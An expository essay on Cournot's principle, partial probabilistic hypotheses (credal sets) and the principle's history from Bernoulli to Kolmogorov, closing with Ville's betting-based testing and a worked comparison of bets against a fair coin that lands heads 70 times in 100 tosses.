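# Cournot's principle and when a partial probabilistic hypothesis counts as refuted

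## Probability claims, partial hypotheses and the problem of refutation

Cournot's principle, named after Antoine Augustin Cournot (1801–1877), connects probabilities with observations. According to the principle, an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen, and if it does, the probability is discredited. Anyone who uses probabilities needs some rule of this kind, because observations almost never contradict a probability claim outright. Game-theoretic probability, a more recent theory that bases probability on betting games, has a more general rule, under which a hypothesis counts as refuted when someone who bets at its odds, using a strategy fixed beforehand, multiplies their money by a large factor. This generality matters most for partial hypotheses, which constrain some features of the observations and leave the rest open.

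### Why observations rarely contradict a probability

The claim that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent does not rule out a thousand heads in a row, though such a run would convince nearly anyone that the claim is wrong. Under the claim, the run has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly 1 in 10³⁰¹, but so does every other particular sequence of a thousand tosses, including the one that actually occurs. No result contradicts the claim in the way a white raven contradicts "all ravens are black". *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) makes the general point that random samples are logically consistent with all the statistical hypotheses under consideration. Treating a very improbable result as a refutation therefore requires a decision, as the philosopher Karl Popper saw.

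Observations can strictly refute a probability claim only if it assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, discusses a sequence in which the observations come in pairs and the second of each pair repeats the first. A single mismatched pair refutes the hypothesis that a sequence follows this pattern.

When a probability is not close to 0 or 1, a test usually applies to a whole theory rather than a single number. Shafer (2018) explains in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* that a probability of 40% for one event has no direct test, but a theory on which many successive events are independent and each has probability 40% gives probabilities close to 1 to many facts about the sequence. With 10,000 such events, the share that happen will fall between 38% and 42% with a probability above 99.99%.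 An observer can check this, although a share outside that range would still be possible, if astonishing.

### True, refuted and useful

Whether a hypothesis is true, whether the evidence refutes it, and whether it is useful to act on are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Nearly every combination of answers is possible. A hypothesis is true if the process behind the observations has the probabilities that the hypothesis gives it. Whether it is refuted depends on the record of observations and the rule used to judge them. Whether it is useful depends on what somebody wants to do.

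Suppose the rule is to reject the hypothesis that a coin is fair if its first ten tosses all land heads. A fair coin does this once in 1,024 trials on average, so among a million fair coins, this rule would reject a true hypothesis about a thousand times. If a coin instead lands heads with probability 0.501, ten million tosses will clearly show the bias, but the coin will still be fair enough to decide who kicks off a match.

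A hypothesis can also be false when there is no prospect of refuting it. Dawid (2004), in *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World*, considers Popper's later view that each toss has a physical propensity to land heads. On that view, the fair-coin model is false if the propensity on toss 1 is anything but 0.5. But nobody has an instrument that measures propensities, so the view gives no workable way to test whether the model is false.

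Dawid also gives a condition under which two different models cannot be distinguished. Suppose toss number i lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/(i + 2), which is 0.83 on the first toss, 0.75 on the second and 0.51 on the ninety-eighth. The fair-coin model then gives the wrong probability for every toss. But the squares of its errors have a finite sum, which makes the two models agree on which events have probability 0 and which have probability 1, even for infinite sequences. No test that relies on such events can distinguish the models. Their forecasts also converge, so after the early tosses someone who keeps using the false model loses almost nothing. Dawid uses the name Jeffreys's law for the principle that there is no need to distinguish between theories if no data could eventually do so.

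Dawid goes further and would drop the notion of a true model altogether. That is reasonable for testing but harder to sustain in learning theory, where guarantees, including Kosoy's main theorem, typically take the form "if this hypothesis is true, the learner will come to forecast in line with it". So we need both the notion of truth and the notion of refutation, along with some account of how they relate.

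### Sets of distributions

A probability distribution over sequences of 0s and 1s gives a probability to every finite beginning, and the probability of each beginning is the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit continuations. For example, the fair-coin distribution gives 1/2 to the beginning 1 and 1/4 to each of 10 and 11. The distribution also determines the expected value of any quantity that depends on finitely many bits. Under the fair-coin distribution, the expected number of 1s in the first two bits is 1.

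Mathematically, a partial hypothesis is usually the set of all probability distributions that meet its constraints. Kosoy calls it an incomplete model and requires the set to be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. A credal set is a convex set of distributions that is also closed, meaning that it contains its limit points.

One of Kosoy's examples is a faulty sensor that reports 0, 1 or 2 and, with probability 0.3, outputs a uniformly random value instead of the real one. Each value therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the underlying process does. The credal set consists of all triples (p₀, p₁, p₂) that add up to 1 and have no entry below 0.1.

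The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the distributions in the set, and the upper expectation is its largest. The expected reading ranges from 0.3, under the triple (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), to 1.7, under (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the lower and upper expectations of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The reading 2 has lower probability 0.1 and upper probability 0.8.

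Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not change the upper and lower expectations. The hypothesis "the probability of heads is either 1/4 or 3/4" has the same upper and lower expectations as "the probability of heads is somewhere from 1/4 to 3/4", because an average of two distributions never has a more extreme expected value than both of them do. Conversely, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes that the lower expectations of all quantities together determine a credal set uniquely.

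Credal sets range from a single member, which is just an ordinary distribution, to the set of all distributions, which is called the vacuous model. The vacuous model is always true, so no evidence can refute it, but it is almost useless.

### The running example

One hypothesis about an endless sequence of bits, numbered from 1, is that the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips. It does not cover the even-numbered bits.

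Stated precisely, the hypothesis is that each odd-numbered bit has probability 1/2 of being 1 given all earlier bits, including the even-numbered ones. A looser version would require only that the odd-numbered bits be fair and independent of one another. It would allow a sequence where bit 2 is a fair flip and bit 3 copies it, so anybody who has seen bit 2 can predict bit 3 with certainty, which is not what people normally mean by a coin flip. The strict version excludes that sequence but still allows bit 2 to copy bit 1, or depend on it in any other way, because it does not restrict even-numbered bits. Kosoy treats hypotheses of this type, which fix the probabilities at chosen times given the whole past and leave the other times unrestricted.

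The hypothesis is the set of all distributions P for which P(y1) = P(y0) whenever y is a beginning of even length. Averages and limits of distributions that satisfy these equations also satisfy them, so the set is a credal set. For the first three bits, the equations are P(1) = P(0), P(001) = P(000), P(011) = P(010), P(101) = P(100) and P(111) = P(110). They leave free the probability that bit 2 is 1 after a 0 and the probability that it is 1 after a 1, each of which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Varying these two probabilities gives the following values.

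| Event or quantity | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 3 is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bit 2 is 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit 2 equals bit 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bit 3 equals bit 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three bits are 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Number of 1s in the three bits | 1 | 2 |

Rows three and four show that what is open and what is fixed depends on the order of the bits, as well as on whether they are even or odd. It is open whether bit 2 matches the flip before it, but whether bit 3 matches bit 2 is a fair flip, because bit 3 comes later.

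### The same hypothesis as a list of bets

A partial hypothesis can also take the form of bets on offer. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives an example with a single coin toss. Someone will pay up to 0.28 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and will sell such a ticket for 0.70 or more. If heads has probability p, a customer who sells a ticket at 0.28 gains 0.28 − p on average, and one who buys at 0.70 gains p − 0.70. Neither trade gives the customer an advantage exactly when p is between 0.28 and 0.70, so the two prices define the credal set of distributions with p in that range.

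In the running example, tickets are available only for odd-numbered bits. Before each of these bits, a bettor who has seen all the earlier bits may buy or sell any number of tickets at 1/2 each, and a ticket pays 1 if the bit is 1.

This list determines the set, which consists of the distributions under which no bet on offer has a positive expected profit. Bettors can buy or sell each ticket at the same price, so every expected profit must be 0. For example, a ticket bought only if the sequence begins with 10 has an expected profit of 0 only if P(101) = P(100), which is one of the equations above. The other beginnings of even length give the remaining equations. Conversely, if all the equations hold, every bet is fair, and so is every strategy made up of such bets.

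The prices also agree. de Cooman and Hermans (2008), in *Imprecise probability trees*, set out the definition used in game-theoretic probability: the upper price of a payoff is the smallest starting capital from which some betting strategy is sure to end with at least that payoff. Take a payoff of 1 if the first three bits are all 1. A bettor with 1/4 buys half a ticket on bit 1, which leaves 1/2 if the bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The bettor doesn't bet on bit 2. If bits 1 and 2 are both 1, the bettor buys one ticket on bit 3 and ends with 1 or nothing. So 1/4 is enough. A smaller sum is not, because the set contains a distribution in which bit 2 always equals bit 1. Under that distribution the payoff is worth 1/4 on average, and fair bets cannot raise the average of a smaller sum. The upper price is therefore 1/4, the same as the upper expectation in the table.

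This holds beyond the three-bit example. *Global Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) proves that upper expectations defined by betting and by sets of measures coincide on two broad classes of quantities, which together include most of those people compute in practice.

The two descriptions invite different questions, though. *A Particular Upper Expectation as Global Belief Model* (2020) describes a common reading of the set, on which the set expresses partial information about a single unknown probability measure. On that reading, one can ask whether the hypothesis is true, that is, whether the unknown measure belongs to the set. The list of bets requires no such measure. One can instead ask whether anybody has made a lot of money from the bets, and answer from the record of observations.

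### Why hypotheses stay partial

Ignorance is the most familiar reason. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses the two urns of the Ellsberg paradox. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People typically value a $100 bet on red from the unknown urn below the same bet from the known urn, and likewise for black. No single distribution can produce these valuations, because under any distribution the values of the red and black bets on an urn add up to $100. A credal set can produce them. If the probability of red lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, each bet on the unknown urn has a lower expectation of $30, compared with $50 for the known one.

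Sometimes the theory covers only some of the quantities. In a toy traffic model from the same thesis, residents want a constant amount of leisure on average but switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The model specifies the expected total number of beach and cinema trips, but not how many are of each kind.

The most general reason for using partial hypotheses is that the world is too complex to model completely. Kosoy points out that a forecaster always needs more computation than any of its hypotheses, so a forecaster that has the complete truth among its hypotheses must be more complex than the environment it observes. That is seldom realistic. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the problem with a learner who assumes a coin has a fixed unknown bias and then sees one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the four heads,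 the standard estimate (heads plus one, divided by tosses plus two) gives the next head a probability of 6/9, but eight tails follow. At the end of every block, the estimate favours the side that just came up, and a longer run of the other side follows. With a partial hypothesis, a forecaster can aim to get only some simple features of a complicated world right.

A forecaster who fills the gaps in a partial hypothesis with 50:50 odds is making a definite claim about frequencies. Suppose the hypothesis leaves the even-numbered bits open, and they all turn out to be 1. After twenty bits, an event of probability 1 in 1,024 has occurred under the completed hypothesis that every bit is a fair flip, but nothing unusual has occurred under the partial hypothesis, because it assigns no probabilities to the even-numbered bits.

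### What a refutation criterion should deliver

According to *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, statisticians have long wanted a test that is unlikely to reject a true hypothesis and likely to reject a false one. For a partial hypothesis, the chance of a false rejection must be small under every distribution the hypothesis allows, since any of them might be the true one.

A simple test of the running example counts the 1s among the first thousand odd-numbered bits and rejects at 550 or more. Under every distribution in the set, those bits are independent fair flips, whatever the even-numbered bits do, so the chance of a false refutation is below 1 in 1,000. If the odd-numbered bits come up 1 with probability 0.6, the test rejects more than 99.9% of the time. If they alternate strictly between 0 and 1, it never rejects, because the count is always 500. A test's power thus depends on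 the alternative, and *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* notes that typically no single test has the greatest power against every alternative. The paper also requires that the chance of correctly rejecting a false hypothesis not drop much as the sample grows. Many standard tests fail this requirement, so a larger replication of a correct study can be less likely to succeed than the original.

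A criterion should also not test what the hypothesis leaves open. This is part of the demand on false refutations. Consider a test that counts 1s among all of the first 2,000 bits and rejects at 1,100. If every even-numbered bit is 1, the count will be around 1,500 and the test will reject, but a distribution with that property belongs to the set, so the rejection is false. An event can count as evidence against a partial hypothesis only if its upper probability is small. The upper probability of at least 550 1s among the 1,000 odd-numbered bits is below 1/1,000, while that of 1s in all 1,000 even-numbered positions is 1.

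A tester may still use the even-numbered bits. If the odd-numbered bits keep repeating the even-numbered bits just before them, that counts against the hypothesis as much as a surplus of 1s does, and a tester can detect this pattern only by looking at both.

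## Cournot's principle from Bernoulli to its decline

People relied on near-certainty long before they put numbers on it. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer 2024) quotes the French theologian Jean Gerson (1363–1429), who wrote of a moral certainty that comes from probable conjectures rather than proof. Over the following centuries, scholars gave this idea numerical thresholds, then used it to analyse data. Cournot and his successors made it the source of probability's meaning. The idea was first called Cournot's principle in 1949, shortly before it went out of favour.

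### Moral certainty and its thresholds

The Swiss mathematician Jacob Bernoulli (1655–1705) supplied the first thresholds. His *The Art of Conjecturing*, published posthumously in 1713, defines probability as a degree of certainty, a fraction of the whole. Something is morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can perceive the difference, and morally impossible if its probability is no larger than that difference. If 999/1000 is enough for moral certainty, then 1/1000 amounts to moral impossibility. Since complete certainty is rare, people have to treat moral certainty as complete certainty. Bernoulli wanted magistrates to set the limit, perhaps at 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would have a fixed standard and could not favour one side.

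For Bernoulli, probability measures what somebody knows. Once a die has left the hand, its position and speed determine how it will fall, and the result is uncertain only because we can't calculate it. Moral certainty is then a rule about when a person may stop doubting. Bernoulli also gave this rule a use outside the courtroom by proving that, in a long enough sequence of independent trials, the frequency of an event will with very high probability be close to its probability. Shafer and Vovk's *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2003) explains that Bernoulli treated this high probability as moral certainty and so used the frequency to estimate the probability.

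In the 1760s the French mathematician Jean d'Alembert asked whether extremely improbable events are possible at all. He thought a run of a hundred heads was metaphysically possible but physically impossible, meaning that it had never happened and never would. With a fair coin, the probability of such a run is about 1 in 10³⁰. In 1777 the naturalist Georges-Louis Buffon replaced this sharp division with a scale. He called an event of probability 9,999/10,000 morally certain and treated physical certainty as a much higher degree of the same thing. His example of physical certainty was the next sunrise, for which he gave odds of 2 to the power 2,189,999, doubling the odds for each day after the first in 6,000 years.

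Thresholds became a tool for analysing data in the 1820s. Pierre-Simon Laplace had proved in 1810 that the average of many independent quantities approximately follows the normal distribution, whatever their individual distributions. This allowed statisticians to calculate how far an average was likely to stray by chance. *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (Shafer, 2026) reproduces a table that Joseph Fourier published in 1826 in a report of the Paris statistics bureau. It lists the deviations that a normal quantity exceeds with probability 1/2, 1/20, 1/200, 1/2,000 and 1/20,000. The last is about 4.06 standard deviations. Fourier set the limit for practical certainty slightly higher, at about 4.24 standard deviations, which a normal quantity exceeds with a probability of roughly 1 in 45,000.

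Siméon-Denis Poisson used Laplace's theory in 1830 to argue that chance could not explain why the ratio of boys to girls was lower among illegitimate births than among legitimate ones. This was in effect a significance test. Poisson's data covered about ten million births from a single decade, and his argument met the still familiar objection that it was unclear what larger population these births were a random sample of. According to Shafer, misuse of Laplace's theory discredited it so badly in France that it was almost forgotten there by the end of the century.

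### Cournot's claim of 1843

In *Exposition of the Theory of Chances and Probabilities* (1843, translated from French by Oscar Sheynin in 2013), Cournot asks whether probability theory is just an intellectual game or describes laws of the real world. Mathematics can't settle this, because it only yields ratios between numbers of combinations.

Cournot's answer begins with the idea that a chance event happens when independent chains of causes meet. If two brothers serve in the same corps and die in the same battle, their kinship may help explain it, since the younger may have followed the elder into the army. If they die on the same day while serving on different frontiers, the coincidence is due to chance. On this view chance is a feature of the world, whereas Bernoulli had attributed it to our ignorance.

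Cournot then turned to things that are mathematically possible but never happen. A cone does not balance on its tip. A blow to a sphere is never aimed so exactly at the centre that it causes no spin, and a disc dropped on a tiled floor never lands with its centre exactly where a tile's diagonals cross. Each of these would need one exact position out of infinitely many. The crossing point takes up none of the tile's area, so the probability of hitting it is infinitely small. Cournot considered large gaps between frequency and probability over a long run of trials physically impossible in the same way.

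He added that only the impossibility of such events gives the theory of probability its "objective and phenomenal value". "Phenomenal" is a reference to Immanuel Kant, who used the word for things as we experience them. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, believe Cournot was the first to say this explicitly about probability. His claim is much bigger than Bernoulli's, which offered moral certainty as a practical necessity to people who already knew what a probability was. Cournot held that the theory has no bearing on experience unless such events are treated as impossible.

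Martin (1994), in *La valeur objective du calcul des probabilités selon Cournot*, argues that Cournot's principle of physical impossibility differs from the principle of negligible probabilities that later authors named after him. Cournot's wording suggests one difference, which is that he ruled out events of infinitely small probability, while his successors ruled out events of small probability, such as one in a million. A large deviation in a finite run of coin tosses always has positive probability, so only the later version applies to actual data. French probabilists saw little difference between the two versions, because they regarded the infinitely small as an idealization of the very small. Mathematicians writing in German generally accepted that probability zero meant impossibility, but were wary of saying the same about small probabilities.

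Physicists were meanwhile applying the idea. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann explained that processes such as the spread of heat do not reverse because the states they would have to return to have a vanishingly small probability.

### The only law of chance

In the early twentieth century the principle's main advocates were in Russia and France. Aleksandr Chuprov, a professor of statistics in St Petersburg, called it "Cournot's lemma" in 1910 and considered it basic to reasoning about probabilities. In France, Jacques Hadamard wrote in 1922 that probability theory has two basic notions, equally likely events and very unlikely events. Equal likelihood is a mathematical assumption that nobody can verify. If someone throws a cup of sand in the air, one grain may well be more likely than another to land first. But the probability that any particular grain lands first is negligible, so the principle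 still applies.

Hadamard's remark matters for partial hypotheses. Suppose the cup holds a billion grains and we assume only that no grain is more than a hundred times as likely to land first as the average grain. This assumption leaves the exact distribution open but implies that no grain has a probability above 1 in 10 million of landing first. That bound is enough to apply Cournot's principle, which requires only that the upper probability be small.

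Paul Lévy, a student of Hadamard's, distinguished the roles of equally likely cases and very unlikely events in his 1925 textbook. He held that equally likely cases are enough for the mathematics, but that probabilities based on them alone are subjective. The results acquire practical meaning only through the notion of a very unlikely event. With that notion and Bernoulli's theorem, Lévy could treat the probability of an event as a physical constant, like length or weight, that people measure approximately by an agreed method, in this case by counting frequencies.

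Émile Borel worked out the most detailed thresholds. In 1939 he put the limit for a negligible probability at 10⁻⁶ on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the cosmic scale. A single threshold would not work at every scale, because an event with a daily chance of one in a million happens to a given person about once in 2,700 years but to about 8,000 people every day in a population of eight billion. Borel called the principle "the fundamental law of chance" in 1941 and, from 1943, "the only law of chance".

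### How the strong form leads to frequencies

Three claims are easily confused here. According to the strong form of the principle, an event of very small probability that is singled out before a trial will not happen on that trial. According to the weak form, such events happen only rarely over many trials. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov adopted the strong form, while Chuprov and Maurice Fréchet preferred the weak one. The third claim, the bridge thesis, is that the principle is the only connection between probability theory and facts. Lévy stated it most clearly. Someone could accept the strong form and still think there are other connections.

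The strong form and Bernoulli's theorem together explain why probabilities show up as frequencies. Under the hypothesis that a coin is fair and its tosses are independent, the probability that the share of heads in n tosses misses 1/2 by 0.01 or more is at most 2e^(−0.0002n), which falls below any threshold if n is large enough. An observer can treat the whole run as one trial and choose a threshold and a sufficiently large n before the first toss. A miss of 0.01 or more is then an event of negligible probability singled out in advance. By the strong form, it will not happen, so the share of heads in this particular run will lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The same argument applies to any probability p and margin ε, with the bound 2e^(−2nε²).

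The number of tosses needed depends on the threshold. The figures below come from the bound and are rounded up to the next thousand.

| Threshold for a negligible probability | Tosses that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (Bernoulli's looser limit) | 27,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (Bernoulli's stricter limit) | 39,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 50,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ (Borel, human scale) | 73,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ (Borel, terrestrial scale) | 177,000 |
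| 10⁻⁵⁰ (Borel, cosmic scale) | 580,000 |

Tightening the threshold from one in a million to Borel's cosmic limit requires only about eight times as many tosses, so with plenty of data the choice of threshold makes little difference to whether frequencies can be predicted. The choice matters much more in short runs. Ten heads in ten tosses has probability 1/1,024, which is just below Bernoulli's stricter limit but well above Buffon's.

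The strong form also provides a rule for testing. If the share of heads in the run is 0.52, the hypothesis is discredited, and no separate theory of significance is needed.

The weak form implies only that in many long runs, the frequency will usually be close to the probability. The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo began his 1919 textbook with this statement, which he called the empirical law of chance. But a statistician who estimates a probability typically has one run, and must assume that what usually happens has happened this time. Shafer and Vovk point out that this assumption is the strong form. Kolmogorov wrote that it was reasonable only if there was some reason to think the case at hand had no special features. A further difficulty is that "usually" refers to frequencies in a longer sequence of runs, and that sequence might be exceptional too.

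The obvious objection to the strong form is that improbable events sometimes happen. The English logician John Venn considered it a common mistake to assume that they won't. In 1886 the German philosopher Johannes von Kries argued that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as some other unlikely event, such as a long run of successes, and doesn't establish what will actually happen. His critique was influential in Germany, where Emanuel Czuber's textbook of 1903 listed Bernoulli, d'Alembert and Buffon among those who had gone wrong.

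Shafer and Vovk describe the disagreement between Cournot and von Kries as partly a quibble about words, because both would act as if the event were not going to happen. They differ over whether to predict that it won't happen. But a test requires that prediction, because a deviation doesn't contradict the claim that a deviation is unlikely. The prediction will occasionally fail even when the hypothesis is true, so the strong form of the principle works better as a rule for making and judging predictions than as a literal truth about what can happen.

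### Kolmogorov's principles A and B

Andrei Kolmogorov's *Grundbegriffe der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1933) gave probability theory the axioms that mathematicians still use. It also has two pages on how the axioms relate to experience, which Shafer and Vovk translate in full. Kolmogorov starts with a set of conditions that can be repeated without limit, such as two flips of a coin. Under further conditions, which he does not specify, an event A has a probability P(A) with two properties:

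- **Principle A.** If the conditions are repeated a large number of times, n, and the event occurs m times, one can be practically certain that m/n will differ only slightly from P(A).
- **Principle B.** If P(A) is very small, one can be practically certain that the event will not occur on a single realization of the conditions.

Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Kolmogorov gives no threshold for "very small".

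Principle A mainly motivates the axioms. A frequency m/n is always between 0 and 1, so a probability should be too. If two events can't both happen, the frequency with which one or the other happens is the sum of their frequencies, so their probabilities should add too.

The coin-tossing argument above derives Principle A from Principle B by applying Principle B to a long run of repetitions, which it assumes are independent. Shafer and Vovk suggest that this larger model may be less accurate than the model of a single trial, which would be a reason for keeping the two principles separate. The Swedish statistician Harald Cramér, who repeated both principles in an influential 1946 textbook, treated Principle B as a special case of Principle A. That is a mistake, because a statement about frequencies in many repetitions implies only the weak form.

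Kolmogorov warned that many statements can each be practically certain without it being practically certain that all of them are true. If 10,000 laboratories each run a series of trials in which a large deviation has probability 1/1,000, about ten will see one. He also warned that an event of probability zero need not be impossible. Principle B implies only that it will not occur on one particular trial. It might still occur once in a very long series of n trials, since its frequency, 1/n, would be close to zero.

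He also denied that every uncertain event has a probability. In a 1951 encyclopedia article, he wrote that the existence of a definite probability under given conditions is a hypothesis that needs justification in each case. This allows theories that cover only some events, although his axioms require an exact probability for every event that a model includes.

The principle got its name long after it was first stated. Chuprov's student Oskar Anderson, who worked in Sofia and later in Munich, wrote in German of "Cournot's lemma" and "Cournot's bridge". At a congress in Paris in 1949, Fréchet objected that a lemma is a purely mathematical result and proposed "Cournot's principle" instead. By 1955 he had come to think that this gave Cournot too much credit and switched to "the principle of Buffon and Cournot", but nobody else adopted that name.

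### Why the principle declined

Bruno de Finetti, who attended the same congress, introduced the name into English in 1951, when he complained about "the so-called principle of Cournot". For de Finetti, a probability is a person's own degree of belief. Anyone who gives an event a tiny probability will already act as if it won't happen, so he considered the principle a tautology that didn't connect probability to anything outside the person. He later distinguished forecasts, which preserve uncertainty, from predictions, which pick out what will happen and may turn out false, and he approved only of forecasts. His position is consistent, but it gives no criterion for when observations discredit someone's probabilities, which is what the principle was meant to provide.

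Statistical testing was also acquiring a different foundation. Anderson and the Dutch statistician David van Dantzig wanted to base it on Cournot's principle, but Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of modern testing theory, found this incomprehensible. He treated a test as a rule for decisions, to be judged by how often it leads to errors. This approach still relies on the principle, although it seems to require no belief about any single case. If a scientist always tests at the 5% level, it is only highly probable that they will wrongly reject about 5% of the true hypotheses they test over a career. To expect that result, one has to treat a high probability as practical certainty.

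Mathematicians adopted Kolmogorov's axioms without his explanation of them. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, finds no mention of the principle in the major textbooks by Boris Gnedenko (1950) and Michel Loève (1955). The last mathematical probability textbook in which he finds it is Hans Richter's, from 1956. The American mathematician Joseph Doob, who extended the axioms to processes that unfold continuously over time, thought that practitioners could work out the applications for themselves. The timing was unfortunate, because such processes often can't be repeated. The Dow Jones average since 1896, for example, is a single history, so there are no repetitions from which to calculate a frequency. The strong form of Cournot's principle still applies because it needs only one trial.

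Shafer attributes the decline largely to the disruption of the 1930s and 1940s. Leadership in probability theory passed from Paris to Moscow, where philosophical discussion could be dangerous, and to the United States, where mathematicians often despised it. Philosophers who had fled central Europe came to dominate the philosophy of probability in English, and their tradition had long ignored Cournot's principle. The older advocates eventually died, and no younger generation was willing to argue for the principle. The deaths alone can't explain the decline, since Lévy lived until 1971 and Kolmogorov until 1987.

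Shafer wants to revive the principle, so he has some reason to look for causes of its decline other than its faults. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, whom Shafer quotes, call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy" and wonder whether eminent mathematicians used it to dismiss philosophical problems. If they are right, the decline hardly needs a historical explanation. But the objection that improbable events can happen was already familiar in the nineteenth century, and the principle flourished for decades afterwards, so the objection doesn't explain why support collapsed when it did.

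In his 2024 account, Shafer suggests another explanation that fits the dates better. Earlier authors worked out probabilities for particular events as they needed them. After Kolmogorov, authors normally started with a distribution that covers every possible outcome, which made it much more conspicuous that some improbable outcome always occurs, as in a lottery. If he is right, Kolmogorov's axioms contributed to the principle's decline by making this old difficulty look decisive.

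Statisticians kept using Cournot's principle after it declined as a doctrine. Shafer (2016), in *What does "frequentist" mean?*, argues that frequentists still rely on it whenever they test a model against observations. In 1939, the French mathematician Jean Ville had already restated the principle in terms of betting, which made it better suited to testing.

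## Testing a forecast by betting against it

In his restatement, Ville treats a forecaster's probabilities as ticket prices, like those in the running example. If a trader gets rich at these prices, that is evidence against the forecasts.

### One round of the game

*Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting* (Shafer, 2023) describes the simplest version as a game with three players. Forecaster states probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality produces the outcomes. They take turns and see each other's moves. One person may play two of the roles, as a scientist does when testing their own theory.

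Skeptic starts with a capital of 1. Before a coin toss, Forecaster announces a probability p for heads, which is the price of a ticket that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails. Skeptic then chooses a number M of tickets to buy, or to sell if M is negative. Finally Reality produces the outcome y, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and Skeptic's capital changes by the profit or loss:

new capital = old capital + M(y − p)

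Skeptic may not make a bet that could take the capital below 0, so Skeptic can lose no more than the initial 1.

Suppose p is 1/2 and Skeptic spends 0.40 on 0.8 tickets. Heads raises the capital from 1 to 1.40, and tails lowers it to 0.60. If Skeptic always spends 40% of the current capital on tickets, each head multiplies the capital by 1.4 and each tail by 0.6, so two heads in a row raise it to 1.96. The bets can use play money because only the factor by which the capital grows matters.

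Forecaster doesn't need a theory that covers everything in advance. A weather forecaster may decide each morning what to forecast that day, and Skeptic can still bet on it. Forecasts may also change before the outcome is known. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, gives the example of Nate Silver, who announced in January 2020 that he would regularly update his probabilities for who would win the Democratic presidential nomination. A bettor could have sold each day's holdings at Silver's new prices and bought others. Forecaster also doesn't have to offer a bet on everything, so a partial hypothesis can be tested in the same way, with fewer bets available to Skeptic.

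### Ville's inequality

If Forecaster's probabilities are correct, heads has probability p given everything that has happened so far. The expected profit on M tickets is then M(p − p) = 0, so Skeptic's expected capital after the toss equals his capital before it. A nonnegative capital process that starts at 1 and has this property is a test martingale. If Skeptic can also throw money away, his expected capital may fall, and the process is a test supermartingale.

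Ville's inequality states that if the hypothesis holds, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c. The proof is short:

1. Choose any betting strategy and any number of rounds N. Imagine a second bettor who copies the strategy until the capital first reaches c, and then stops betting.
2. The copier also starts with 1, never goes below 0 and expects no growth, so the copier's expected capital after N rounds is at most 1.
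3. If the original strategy reaches c at any time during the N rounds, the copier still has at least c at the end. The copier's expected capital is therefore at least c times the probability that this happens.
4. So c times that probability is at most 1, and the probability is at most 1/c. This is true for every N, so it is also true without a time limit.

Someone who bets against a correct forecaster has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying their starting money by 20, however long they keep betting.

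### Small probabilities as bets

Testing a forecast by Cournot's principle is a special case of betting against it. Suppose a tester picks an event of probability a in advance. A ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs a, so a capital of 1 buys 1/a tickets. If the event happens, the tester multiplies their money by 1/a, and otherwise they lose it all.

If nobody sells tickets on the event itself, Skeptic can build the bet from smaller ones, as in the three-bit example. To bet on ten heads in a row, Skeptic stakes everything on heads at each toss, and ends with 1,024 times the starting capital if all ten land heads.

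Conversely, every strategy that Skeptic fixes before the first toss defines an improbable event, namely that the strategy multiplies the capital by 1/a. By Ville's inequality, that event has probability at most a. The probability of an event is therefore the smallest number a for which some strategy multiplies its capital by 1/a whenever the event happens. This is the game-theoretic definition of upper price, applied to a ticket on the event.

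Since each principle can be translated into the other, either could come first. Shafer proposes starting with the betting version, partly because people can understand it without being told what probability really means. Betting also forces people to single out the event in advance, since they can't place a bet without declaring it. But the old objection that improbable events sometimes happen still applies, because bettors sometimes get lucky. Ville's inequality only limits how often they do.

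Betting adds to Cournot's principle by giving a graded measure of the evidence against a forecast. A bet on a single event to which the forecast gives probability a either multiplies the stake by 1/a or loses it, but other bets can have results in between.

### Seventy heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and it lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. The table shows how several bets against the hypothesis would have turned out with 70 heads and with 60. The last row is the reciprocal of the one-sided p-value, which is the probability that a fair coin gives at least as many heads as observed. Values are rounded to two significant figures.

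| Bet against the fair coin | Capital after 60 heads | Capital after 70 heads |
|---|---|---|
| As if heads had probability 0.6 | 7.5 | 430 |
| As if heads had probability 0.7 | 0.78 | 3,700 |
| As if heads had probability 0.8 | 0.00021 | 220 |
| Initial stake spread uniformly over all biases | 0.91 | 430 |
| 1 divided by the p-value (not a bet) | 35 | 25,000 |

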